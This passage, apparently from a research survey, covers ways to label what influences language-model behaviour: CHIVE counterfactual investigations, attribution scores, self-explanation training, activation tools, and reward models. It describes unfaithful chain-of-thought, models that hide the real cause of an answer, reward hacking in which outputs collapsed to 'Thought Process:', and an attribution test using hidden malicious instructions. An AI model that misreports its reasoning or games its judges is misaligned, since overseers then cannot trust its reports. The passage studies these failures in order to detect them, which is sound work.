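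Claude Opus 4.6 then screens the prompts, reading each one with all its responses and rating how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. A prompt goes forward if it scores at least 3 and the behaviour meets the minimum rate of 30 percent. This step took the most manual work. When the screener had only written criteria, it kept choosing dull behaviours of the same few kinds, so Karvonen and colleagues repeatedly reviewed its choices and built a pool of 185 examples to guide it. What counts as "unexpected" therefore depends partly on their judgement.

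The screener also writes a yes-or-no question that another model can answer from a single response. For randomNum, the question was whether the response describes the range as ending at or near max. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the same question to every response in every experiment, and the share of "yes" answers is the rate of the behaviour. The wording stays fixed because, if the investigator could change it between experiments, the definition of the error could drift until some edit seemed to work.

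A frozen question can still be flawed. The randomNum question also tells Sonnet to answer "no" if a response never summarises the range, so an edit that merely led Gemma to skip the summary would appear to fix the behaviour.

In the investigation step, an Opus agent proposes causes, edits the prompt to test them and receives new responses after each edit. It runs 10 to 15 experiments for evaluation data, including attempts to refute rival explanations, and 5 to 8 for training data. When the agent renamed max and min to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else in the script, the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on what the names suggested rather than on the arithmetic.

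Finally, a judge model checks whether the frozen question captures the behaviour, whether each edit matches its description, and whether the experiments isolate the proposed cause. It then scores the investigation from 1 to 10. Karvonen and colleagues require a score of at least 8 for investigations used in evaluation and at least 7 for those used in training.

### Why outcomes are labels and explanations are not

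Each investigation produces a written explanation and a set of experiments with measured results. Karvonen and colleagues use only the results as evaluation labels. They turn each chosen experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. Their thresholds, as before, are at least 50 points for a true claim and at most 15 for a false one. Applied to the experiments in the randomNum report, these thresholds give the following labels:

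| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error | Change in points | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – | – |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% | −83 | true |
| Only "max" becomes "a" | 17% | −70 | true |
| Only "min" becomes "offset" | 7% | −80 | true |
| "max" and "min" become "range" and "offset" | 20% | −67 | true |
| "max" and "min" become "upper" and "lower" | 57% | −30 | discarded |
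| The prompt asks for bugs in the function | 43% | −43 | discarded |
| A comment explains what the parameters do | 73% | −13 | false |
| The function appears without the other code | 93% | +7 | false |

In the table, either name alone produces few errors, but the two together produce many. The pair adds about 67 points beyond the names' separate effects, with a standard error of 11, according to the interaction formula from the bridge example. Single edits are enough to detect this interaction, as they were for the two passages that were both needed.

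The investigator's report reached the same conclusion, but it also shows why a written explanation makes a poor label. It lists as "refuted" the idea that Gemma had noticed the problem and kept quiet to be helpful, because errors persisted when the prompt asked for bugs. Yet asking for bugs cut the error rate from 87 to 43 percent. The report says that this helped "somewhat", and it is probably right that reluctance was not the main cause. Still, "refuted" is a strong word when the request removed half the errors, and a model trained on the report would learn to use the word that way.

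A measured outcome avoids this problem because it does not depend on the investigator's interpretation. Renaming the parameters lowers the error rate whether or not the person who suggested it had a good theory. A weak investigator may test uninteresting edits, but the results are still valid. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations, even convincing ones, to be partly wrong or to leave out important causes.

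The labels still depend on language models in two places, the frozen question and the description of the edit. The description matters because the trained model reads it instead of the edited prompt. For evaluation data, Sonnet writes the description by comparing the original and edited prompts without seeing the result, so that the wording cannot reveal the answer.

Each investigation supplies up to two true claims and two false ones. The false claims come from hypotheses the investigator thought worth testing, such as the idea that the surrounding animation code had confused Gemma. A model therefore cannot score well just by rejecting edits that look irrelevant, as it could if the false claims came from random insertions.

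### What the filters leave out

Three filters then remove claims from the evaluation set. The first removes the most claims, and it targets vague causes. A judge scores each proposed mechanism from 1 to 4 for concreteness, and only claims scoring at least 3 stay. A typical rejected mechanism is that a certain combination of story elements makes the model choose a certain name for a character. Small changes to such a prompt may turn "Sarah" into "Anna" for no reason that anyone can state. The second filter is the repeat test described earlier. The third removes the roughly one in ten edits that changed more than one thing.

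For Qwen3-8B, 1,320 investigations produced 4,041 claims. Filtering for concreteness and balancing true and false claims left 1,870, and the other two filters left 1,497. For the larger Qwen3.5-397B, only 1,076 of 3,972 claims remained, because fewer of its odd behaviours had a concrete cause. The filters make the questions fairer, but they also select for behaviour with a simple explanation. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of what CHIVE finds is fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story, whereas developers often worry about behaviour such as a model writing code to fool its grader.

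The thresholds exclude more than the filters do. A behaviour that appears in 40 percent of responses passes the screen, but even an edit that eliminates it lowers the rate by only 40 points, which is too few for a true label. It can produce a true claim only if some edit raises its rate to 90 percent. Karvonen and colleagues would like to include behaviours too rare to pass the screen, but that would require more responses per experiment.

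Influences from several sources are also hard to capture. Aditya and Gerson studied a case where the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve a company's funding email and found in the company's files that its technology was helping to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added a warning for the investors in 65 percent of runs. Removing the ethically charged material lowered the rate to 35 percent, about three times the effect of any other single edit. Only a combination of edits lowered it to about 3 percent.

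In this case, CHIVE's rules would discard the most important single cause, because its effect was 30 points, and wrongly label causes with effects of about 10 points as having no effect. The combined edit moved the rate by 62 points, enough for a true label, but the third filter would remove it for changing several things at once. The average effects of 1.5 to 6 points in the bias search by Arcuschin and colleagues would also count as no effect, unless one application was much more sensitive than the rest.

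That search also found a kind of influence that CHIVE's screener would probably never flag. Gemini gave an ordinary reason for rejecting Christopher Taylor, and the influence became visible only in comparison with the response to Christina. CHIVE starts from behaviour that looks strange by itself, so it will tend to miss causes that produce normal-looking answers.

### What an investigation costs

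An investigation for evaluation data costs about $1.90 in Opus fees: $0.96 for the experiments, $0.75 for verification and $0.20 for screening. Verification is expensive because five judges each read the whole record, though Karvonen and colleagues think one judge would probably be enough.

Each investigation for training data costs about $0.90, because it uses fewer experiments and, in the Opus run, one judge. The full run of 28,330 investigations cost about $26,000. The training set used roughly 22,000 of them and contained 36,824 yes-or-no claims, so each label cost around 54 cents.

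These figures leave out the cost of running the target model, which Karvonen and colleagues hosted on their own servers. At 10 responses per experiment and 5 to 8 experiments per investigation, the training run needed 1.4 to 2.3 million responses to edited prompts. They capped responses at 500 tokens, and a model that reasons at length would cost far more to run.

Using a cheaper investigator model can also save money. Karvonen and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-397B produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of the price of Opus. The cost also depends on the share of prompts that yield anything usable. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reran CHIVE on a newer Qwen model and obtained its 4,520 training questions from only 584 of 4,000 prompts.

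### Training on yes-or-no predictions

Karvonen and colleagues train a model on these labels by showing it a conversation that includes its own response, followed by a claim about an edit to the prompt. The model learns to answer "Yes" or "No". They trained two models this way. Opus investigated the small one, Qwen3-8B, so Qwen3-8B's improvement could partly reflect knowledge from a stronger model. That arrangement would not work for the most capable models, which have no stronger model to investigate them, so Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself to produce its training data.

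Both models improved substantially on new claims from WildChat conversations. They also improved on claims from a different source, PETRI, a tool in which one model plays the user and leads the target through long scenarios designed to test its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues compared the trained models with Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations and answered the same questions without this training. They scored each model by how often it gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one. On every set, the trained models scored within 3 percentage points of Opus. Giving Opus tools that read the target's internal activity did not improve its score.

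Removing the filters changed the comparison a little, with the trained models beating Opus by 1.5 and 3.3 points on all the WildChat claims. Most of the advantage came from claims with vague mechanisms, where Qwen3-8B scored 84.8 percent and Opus 82.2. This is a reason to keep vague cases in training data, even if nobody can explain them well. The result may also mean that the models had learned general tendencies that are hard to put into words. It is not evidence that a model used information about its own workings, because a different model trained on the same claims did equally well.

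The most striking result is the transfer to planted cues, which the training did not target. Karvonen and colleagues used Reddit posts asking whether the poster had behaved badly, with the user's opinion of the poster added, and exam questions with cues such as a professor's suggestion. They included only cases where the model had given the answer the cue pointed to, so that a match between answer and cue could not be used to identify the influential cues. By the same thresholds as before, half the cues were influential and half were not.

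The table gives balanced accuracy, calculated from the published rates. The first two columns are for models trained on yes-or-no claims, and the last two are for separate models trained to write explanations, which had to name the cue unprompted.

| | Yes/no: opinions | Yes/no: exam cues | Explanation: opinions | Explanation: exam cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
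| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Opus reading Qwen3-8B's responses | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Opus reading Qwen3.5-397B's responses | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" to almost every question about whether removing the cue would change its answer. After training, it answered "yes" for 82 percent of the influential opinions and only 9 percent of the others, a better result than Opus's. On exam questions, it still answered "yes" for 53 percent of the cues that had made no difference. The large model instead answered "yes" too rarely, and even after training did so for only 11 percent of the influential opinions. Its probabilities ranked the cases better than its answers did, so a lower cut-off for "yes" would have raised its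 score.

The exam results need some caution because the cues sometimes pointed to the correct option, which a model is more likely to have chosen without help. Someone who knew the right answers could therefore guess which cues were influential. Karvonen and colleagues think this probably helped Opus, and it could have helped the trained models too.

Even so, the transfer is unusual, since Hase and Potts found no transfer between planted cues and related questions. CHIVE's training data covers thousands of behaviours, which may be why the training carried over to a kind of question not in the data. As before, though, the question includes the name of the cue.

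Fine-tuning also changes the model, but the labels describe its behaviour before training. To test whether this drift was making the predictions worse, Karvonen and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour in ordinary conversations. The penalty kept that behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve the predictions. The penalty would still be useful because a developer could add this training at the end, with little change to the finished model's behaviour and without collecting new labels.

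### Training on written explanations

A model that could explain its behaviour without being told which edit to consider would be more useful, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained both models on the investigators' reports. They asked the model why it had behaved as it did and trained it to answer with a full first-person report that gave causes, supporting experiments, rejected hypotheses and a conclusion. Training it to give a short paragraph instead worked about as well.

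On planted cues, the large model's score rose from 0.59 to 0.68, slightly above Opus's 0.64. Almost all of the gain came from the forum posts, where the untrained model had never credited the user's opinion. After training, it credited the opinion in 61 percent of the cases where it mattered and 31 percent of those where it did not. Opus scored 0.50 on the forum posts because it credited the user's opinion every time, whether or not it mattered. On exam questions, the large model's score rose only from 0.68 to 0.71.

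Training did not make the small model any better at recognising when a cue had influenced its answer, although counting acknowledgments alone would suggest a large improvement. Before training, the model credited the user's opinion in 1 percent of the cases where the opinion had mattered, and afterwards in 84 percent. But after training it also credited the opinion in 82 percent of the cases where it had made no difference. On exam questions, these two figures were 59 and 58 percent.

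Karvonen and colleagues also tested explanations of the naturally occurring behaviours. They gave five simulators of different ability the conversation and the model's explanation, and asked each to predict the outcomes of CHIVE's experiments. They then compared each simulator's accuracy with its accuracy when it saw only the conversation. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Those from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models wrote confident, specific predictions about edits, and many of these were wrong. A strong simulator could already predict a good deal from the conversation, so relying on the explanation was more likely to replace a correct prediction with a wrong one.

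The training format may have encouraged this confidence. The randomNum report states that Gemma gets the range right about 97 percent of the time with neutral names. The investigator measured that rate, but a model answering a new question has run no experiments, so if it has learned to write in the same style, it will have to make up the numbers.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that both tests may understate what the models learned. The conversations in the training data are long and contain several possible causes, while a prompt with a planted cue is short and contains one obvious candidate. An explanation can also be largely right without covering the edit the simulator has to judge.

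Checking the explanations directly was difficult because they often named something close to the true cause without matching it, and untrained models could look accurate by listing many guesses. Karvonen and colleagues then restricted the test to behaviours with a single clear trigger, such as one phrase, and counted how often an explanation mentioned it. All the models trained on explanations improved on this measure. The improvement is weak evidence, because the same pipeline produced both the training reports and the test answers, so a model could score well by learning which causes the pipeline tends to find.

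### Causes missing from visible reasoning

Karvonen and colleagues ran the pipeline again on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on to see what a chain of thought leaves out. One prompt listed 14 television shows and asked the model to choose two and write a short story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first in the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses.

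Choosing two shows out of 14 at random would include any given show about 4 times in 30. The result is therefore no evidence that popularity helped once the show had lost its place at the top. Popularity may still have mattered, because a disadvantage of being listed last could have cancelled its effect. Putting an obscure show first would test that directly. The forum post that announced CHIVE, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, uses the same example to illustrate that the decisive feature of a prompt may be far from obvious. However, CHIVE can only find causes that someone can edit.

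In another prompt, the user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". The model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. It planned the timeline in detail in its reasoning, but in 27 of the 30 it did not discuss how to portray him. When the investigator replaced Wilson's name with an invented one, the peace-seeking leader appeared in only 3 responses. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had apparently overridden the instruction. Here the reasoning contains no false explanation, but a reader could not have predicted the portrayal from it.

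These are selected examples, so they do not show how common such omissions are. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) did measure a rate, but for a much narrower kind of case. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where giving the same answer to both is a contradiction. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash said that the Ajay River in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina, arguing that the two are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually said no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

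The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was at least 50 points more accurate on one question than on the other and the errors matched a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. Of 4,834 pairs, 13 percent met this standard for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. All of these models are now old. Some of the pairs were flukes, because each question had only ten responses. When they collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, about 76 percent of the pairs still qualified.

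This method takes far less work than CHIVE because the counterfactual input comes from a template and the expected answer follows from logic. However, it applies only to questions with a logical opposite, and the cause remains uncertain. Reversing a question might change which facts the model recalls, in which case its reasoning could be an accurate account of what it recalled. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that this is not the whole explanation, partly because traces of the leaning were present inside the models before they began to reason.

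CHIVE's labels record whether something influenced a response, but a further check is needed to tell whether the response acknowledges it. The experiments show that list position affected the choice of show, but someone had to read the reasoning to see that it mentioned only fame. A judge with a guide to recognising each concept, like the one in the bias search, could do this on a large scale. It could find omissions by checking responses against the true claims about influence, and false attributions by checking them against the false ones.

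Such a judge should read only responses that show the behaviour, because the four responses in which Gemma did not misstate the range have no error to explain. An edit that lowers the rate of a behaviour from 100 to 50 percent gets a true label, but about half of the original responses would probably have shown the behaviour anyway. In a training example based on that label, the model can truthfully acknowledge that the factor made the behaviour more likely, but not that the response would have been different without it.

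## Attribution scores as training targets

CHIVE tests only the causes its investigator proposes, and every test requires generating new responses. Attribution methods avoid both restrictions. They take an existing response and give each part of the prompt an attribution score, a number for how much that part contributed to the response. Most start from the probability the model assigns to the response. Computing this probability takes one forward pass, in which the model processes the prompt and response together without generating any text, so the result has no sampling noise.

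The simplest score, leave-one-out, is the drop in the log-probability of the response when one part of the prompt is deleted. Scoring every sentence in a 98-sentence prompt takes 99 forward passes, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) needed only 32 for a prompt of that length, because it deleted many sentences at once.

### Fitting a linear model to random deletions

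In each ablation, ContextCite keeps or deletes every sentence at random, with equal chances. Let vᵢ be 1 if sentence i stays and 0 if it goes, and let f(v) be the probability of the original response given the sentences that remain. The method then fits a linear model:

log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ

The weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i. The left side is the log-odds of the response, which can take any value, whereas a linear prediction of the probability itself could exceed 1. To choose the weights, ContextCite uses a technique called LASSO, which minimises

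average squared error of the fit + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

The second term penalises every weight, so sentences with little effect get a weight of exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a typical statement depends on only a handful of sentences, even in a long text, which is why this penalty suits the problem and why so few ablations are enough.

Here is an invented example. A user asks whether a ferry will be running on 1 April, and the model answers "Probably not". The prompt has four sentences:

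- A: The ferry is closed for repairs in March.
- B: The harbour master expects the repairs to overrun.
- C: A ticket costs £6.
- D: The café is on the upper deck.

| Sentences kept | Probability of "Probably not" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 90% | 2.2 |
| A, B | 88% | 2.0 |
| A, C | 31% | −0.8 |
| A, D | 27% | −1.0 |
| B, C | 55% | 0.2 |
| B, D | 50% | 0.0 |
| C, D | 6% | −2.8 |
| none | 5% | −3.0 |

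These eight ablations are balanced, so without the penalty each weight is the average log-odds with the sentence minus the average without it. This gives 1.1 − (−1.9) = 3.0 for B, 2.0 for A, 0.2 for C and 0 for D. With λ = 0.25, the penalty moves each weight towards zero by up to 0.5, which leaves 2.5 for B, 1.5 for A and 0 for C and D.

### Shapley values, gradients and attention

Shapley averaging, a method from game theory, adds the parts of the prompt one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each part makes when added. In the ferry example, the effects on the log-odds add up, so Shapley averaging, leave-one-out and the unpenalised linear model all give the same scores. The scores differ when parts depend on each other. For the two bridge passages that were each sufficient alone, leave-one-out gives each a score of 0, while Shapley averaging gives each 42.5 percentage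 points. Shapley averaging also gives each passage 42.5 points when the model needs both, so the score alone does not distinguish the two cases. Computing exact Shapley scores requires testing every combination of parts, so in practice researchers test a sample. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses such scores to decide which passages to keep in a prompt, reports that leave-one-out is a reasonable choice when compute is limited, but less accurate.

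Without deleting any text, gradient methods calculate how sensitive the response's log-probability is to a tiny change in the internal vector that represents each word. A common version adds up the sizes of these sensitivities but ignores their signs, so a sentence that made the answer less likely can score as high as one that made it more likely. The effect of a tiny change can also poorly predict the effect of deletion. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that gradients can underestimate the effect of deletion, and that fitted linear models can fail when parts of the prompt interact.

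Attention weights take even less extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. They set how much each earlier word contributes to the processing of the current one, and a model has hundreds of sets of them, called heads. Averaging over all the heads worked almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but badly for Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) therefore introduces AT2, a method that learns how much weight to give each head. AT2 runs 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples and fits one coefficient per head to predict their effects. It then scores new prompts about as well as ContextCite does, without any ablations.

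### What a score costs

The table compares the cost of scoring one response with the cost of direct resampling at 10 runs per version.

| Method | Prompt of 20 sentences | Prompt of 98 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Direct resampling | 210 new responses | 990 new responses |
| Leave-one-out | 21 forward passes | 99 forward passes |
| ContextCite | 32 forward passes | 32 forward passes |
| Exact Shapley values | about 1 million forward passes | about 3 × 10²⁹ forward passes |
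| Gradient | one forward and one backward pass | the same |
| AT2, once trained | less than half a forward pass | the same |

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, so it uses less total compute than ContextCite after roughly 2,000 responses. Another way to reduce compute is to run the ablations on a smaller model from the same family, but *AttriBoT* (2024) found that scores from smaller models match those of the model under study less closely.

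Few of these shortcuts have an accuracy guarantee, but Liaw and colleagues prove one for an approximation to leave-one-out. The number of model evaluations it needs depends on the required accuracy, not the length of the prompt, and halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many evaluations. The proof assumes that the effects of interactions between words shrink rapidly as the interactions become more complicated. Measurements on a one-billion-parameter model were consistent with this assumption, but the method is new and each evaluation takes more compute than an ordinary forward pass.

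These methods save a lot of computation by never generating a new response, but their scores therefore reflect only the probability of one exact text. An influence label concerns how often the model gives an answer in any wording. Deleting a sentence may make a particular phrasing much less likely without changing the verdict. If the model reasons before answering, scoring only the final verdict can miss a suggestion that acted earlier, through the reasoning. The fixed-response comparison by Im and colleagues has the same limitation.

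### Training a model to name the highest-scoring word

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, turned leave-one-out scores into training examples. They used two older open models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, on three tasks: judging whether a tweet is positive or negative, deciding how two sentences relate (SNLI), and sorting news headlines by topic. For a text x and the model's own answer ŷ, the score of a word w is

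I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x with w blanked out)

The word with the highest score becomes the label. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, that might be "hate". Doi and colleagues wrote the explanations in three styles, which train the model to name the word, repeat the sentence with the word blanked out, or change the word so that the model's answer would flip, as in "I love waking up early". Each training run used 50,000 explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples from the models' original training to preserve their other skills.

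An explanation passes the test if the edit changes the model's answer. The table gives the percentage that passed before and after training.

| Model and style | Tweets | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, name the word | 12 → 30 | 20 → 46 | 25 → 20 |
| 7B, blank it out | 10 → 27 | 24 → 36 | 24 → 32 |
| 7B, change it | 17 → 24 | 8 → 17 | 9 → 25 |
| 13B, name the word | 14 → 26 | 18 → 30 | 19 → 28 |
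| 13B, blank it out | 11 → 20 | 32 → 31 | 15 → 27 |
| 13B, change it | 30 → 60 | 24 → 19 | 5 → 42 |

Scores rose in 15 of the 18 cases. Training the same models on correct classifications without explanations mostly left scores about the same or lowered them, so most of the gain came from the explanations.

The scores after training are low partly because removing a single word rarely changes the model's answer about a tweet. Blanking out the highest-scoring word changed the answer in only 34 percent of the 7B model's training examples and 30 percent of the 13B model's. Because there are only two possible answers, choosing a different word could rarely do better. The trained models' scores of 30 and 26 percent are therefore close to the maximum for one-word explanations. About two thirds of the training labels name a word whose removal leaves the answer unchanged. Every example is labelled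 with its most influential word, even when no word had much influence, so a model trained this way never learns to answer "none".

The news results warrant more caution. After training on the name-the-word style, accuracy at sorting headlines fell from 75 to 53 percent for the smaller model and from 82 to 60 percent for the larger. Drops of this size mean the models were explaining different decisions than before, although Doi and colleagues regard performance as sufficiently preserved. If the new decisions were less settled, a small edit would flip them more easily, which could account for some of the larger model's gain.

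Naming the word transferred best to new tasks, and the other two styles did not transfer reliably. After training on tweets in this style, the 13B model improved by 7 points on sentence pairs and 4 on news. When allowed to name several words, it passed 44 percent of the time, up from 23. Training in one style often helped in the others too. Doi and colleagues doubt that the models learned a fixed trick, because the words they named suited the task ("hate" and "not" for tweets, "Iraq" and "Google" for news). However, a person who had never seen the model would probably pick such words too.

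Making the labels took 21 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 30 for the larger, more than twice as long as the training. That is little compute for 50,000 labels, but the texts were short, averaging about 13 words, and each answer was a single label.

### Comparing an answer with its explanation

A one-word explanation is easy to label. For ordinary prose, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, calculate two sets of scores, one for how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and one for how much it contributed to the text of the explanation. They then compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

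ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + … + dₘ²) / ( m(m² − 1) )

Here dᵢ is the difference between word i's ranks in the two lists, and m is the number of words. ρ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones. If four words rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for the answer and 1, 3, 2, 4 for the explanation, ρ is 0.8.

They applied this to over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two small Llama models. The rigorous Shapley-based version of the comparison takes over four minutes per example, or nearly eight months of computing for that many answers, so they used two faster methods. LIME, much like ContextCite, fits a linear model to random ablations, and they used 500 ablations per text. Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG) adds up gradients over 25 steps between a blank input and the real one.

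On common-sense questions, the average correlation for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with LIG. Both figures suggest a wide gap between what drives an answer and what drives its explanation, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the method. Correct answers were no more consistent with their explanations than wrong answers were.

The model wrote five explanations for each answer, which were scored with LIME; the best of the five averaged 0.32 and the worst 0.05. Admoni and colleagues then used these explanations for direct preference optimisation, which makes one text more likely relative to another, with the best as the preferred text and the worst as the rejected one. Some of the difference within each pair may be noise, because LIME's ablations are random and choosing the highest and lowest scores favours scores with large random errors.

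The average correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.206, and from 0.050 to 0.079 for the worst explanations, while accuracy hardly changed. When the trained model explained the original model's answers, the average was 0.202, so most of the gain did not require changing the answers. Training the model to imitate only the best explanations, with no rejected ones for contrast, lowered the average to 0.107. The trained Llama models also improved by 10 to 14 percent on other question sets. A Qwen model barely improved, with its worst explanations going from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

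The gains mostly disappeared when a different attribution method did the scoring. Admoni and colleagues conclude that each method captures a different notion of importance. Their own comparison supports a harsher reading, because LIME and LIG agreed about as often as two random rankings of five explanations would. The two methods chose the same best explanation about 20 percent of the time, and agreement on the top three was about 60 percent. Admoni and colleagues also argue that the training did not exploit quirks of one method, because a second measure of similarity improved too. But that measure uses the same attribution scores, so it would share their quirks.

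The correlation also does not reflect what the explanation claims. Suppose a professor's suggestion decided an answer, and the explanation reads "I ignored the professor's opinion". The model could not have written that sentence without the suggestion in the prompt, so the suggestion would score highly for both the answer and the explanation, and the metric would count a false denial as consistent.

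*Faithful Serum* (2026) guides the model's attention while it explains itself, without any training. Because the model's weights don't change, this avoids the drift in behaviour that fine-tuning can cause, but the guidance has to run for every explanation and the model doesn't learn from it.

### From a score to a label

Turning an attribution score into an influence label requires a threshold, but the same score can correspond to very different changes in the answer's probability. In the ferry example, sentence A adds 2 to the log-odds, and removing it from the full prompt lowers the probability of the answer from 90 to 55 percent. If the probability had started at 99.3 percent, removing a sentence with the same weight would have lowered it only to 95.3 percent. A threshold on the weight would treat these drops of 35 and 4 points alike.

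A low score is also ambiguous because the model may already know what the passage says. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then asked questions with six passages attached, three from that collection and three from texts the models had not seen in this training. Fine-tuning changed the rankings from four attribution methods, with an overlap of 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. Three of the methods, including ContextCite, also gave lower scores overall. When Trinh and colleagues used the scores to guess which passages the model had already learned, the best result was 52 percent, against 50 for chance.

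Trinh and colleagues criticise *SelfCite* (2025), which uses the effects of deletion in a training reward, for treating attribution scores as direct evidence. They count the changed rankings as a failure, arguing that a passage supports an answer whether or not the model knows its content. A lower score can still measure influence correctly, but it does not prove that the passage was irrelevant.

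Even an accurate high score does not show why a word mattered. In the animation script that misled Gemma, accurate scores would probably pick out the parameter names "max" and "min". They could not show that "upper" and "lower" cause the same error more often than "a" and "b" do, the comparison that identifies the suggestion of a range as the cause. Deleting the names would break the code. Finding the reason requires replacing the word with one chosen to test a particular hypothesis, which an attribution method does not supply.

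Once a program has written "the most important word was 'hate'" into 50,000 examples, the text doesn't show which method chose the word or how narrowly it outscored the other words. The usual quality checks may not help, because they share the methods' assumptions. One common check deletes the highest-scoring parts and measures how far the answer's probability falls. As Trinh and colleagues point out, this favours methods that build their scores from the same kind of deletion.

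Scores are more useful for deciding what to resample than as training targets. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a text and the model obeyed them, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95 percent of the time. An investigator could use 32 forward passes to score all the sentences in a 98-sentence prompt, resample the answer without the top three, and base the labels on the results. Influences that the scores missed would still go unlabelled.

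### Reading the model's internal activity

Some tools try to describe in words what a model represents internally. If they could show why it gave an answer, they would supply labels without deletions or edits. Karvonen and colleagues tested three of these tools on CHIVE's claims. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen word. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into separate features, each with a short label.

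Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits no better with up to five queries to one of the tools than from the conversation alone. The same was true of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the result did not change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings to get more out of each tool. Opus did take the tools' output into account. The output sometimes helped, for example by revealing that the model had memorised something, but it misled Opus about as often.

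The descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder nearly always covered both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the true claims. This is understandable, because an activation reflects what the model represents at one point in one run, while influence is a difference between two runs. A description that mentions "maximum" next to a wrong number does not show whether a different name would have prevented the error.

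These tools had done well in earlier tests where researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. In those tests, an investigator can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so its presence in the activations is unsurprising. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it.

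They did not let the tools change any activations, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. Someone making labels has no such reason to avoid this and could change an activation to see whether the answer changes. But *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that common ways of doing this often push a model into internal states it would not normally enter. Some of these shifts are harmless because they are in directions that do not affect the behaviour. Others activate pathways that are normally dormant, and a label based on the resulting change would record an influence that is absent in ordinary use.

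Unnatural activations are harder to spot than the black squares on the brain scan, which caused a similar problem, because an unnatural activation is a list of numbers that looks much like any other. The same paper adapts a training penalty that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones, which makes harmful shifts less likely. Where an edit to the prompt can change the same factor, resampling answers to the edited prompt provides a check without intervening on the activations.

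## Rewards that a plausible but false explanation can earn

Influence labels are hard to produce, and developers already have an easier way to score explanations. In preference training, a reward model (a network that imitates human judgements) takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

Suppose a model answers the same maths problem twice and writes the same correct derivation each time, but the second time it copied the answer from the prompt and made up the derivation to match. A judge that sees only the prompt, the answer and the explanation will give both responses the same score, however capable it is, because the texts are identical. If admitting the copying would lower the score, training favours the invented derivation over an honest response.

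Judge models also miss problems that are visible in the text. *C2-Faith* (2026) removed steps from verified chains of reasoning and found that judge models consistently overrated how complete the remaining text was. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) tested eleven ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning, including judge models, on over 1,000 expert-annotated examples. Detection was harder when the reasoning came from more advanced models.

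Training can lead a model to exploit a small weakness in a judge in most of its outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, the judge tended to approve responses that opened like careful reasoning, and by the end of training, 94 percent of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

### A reward model that pays for silence

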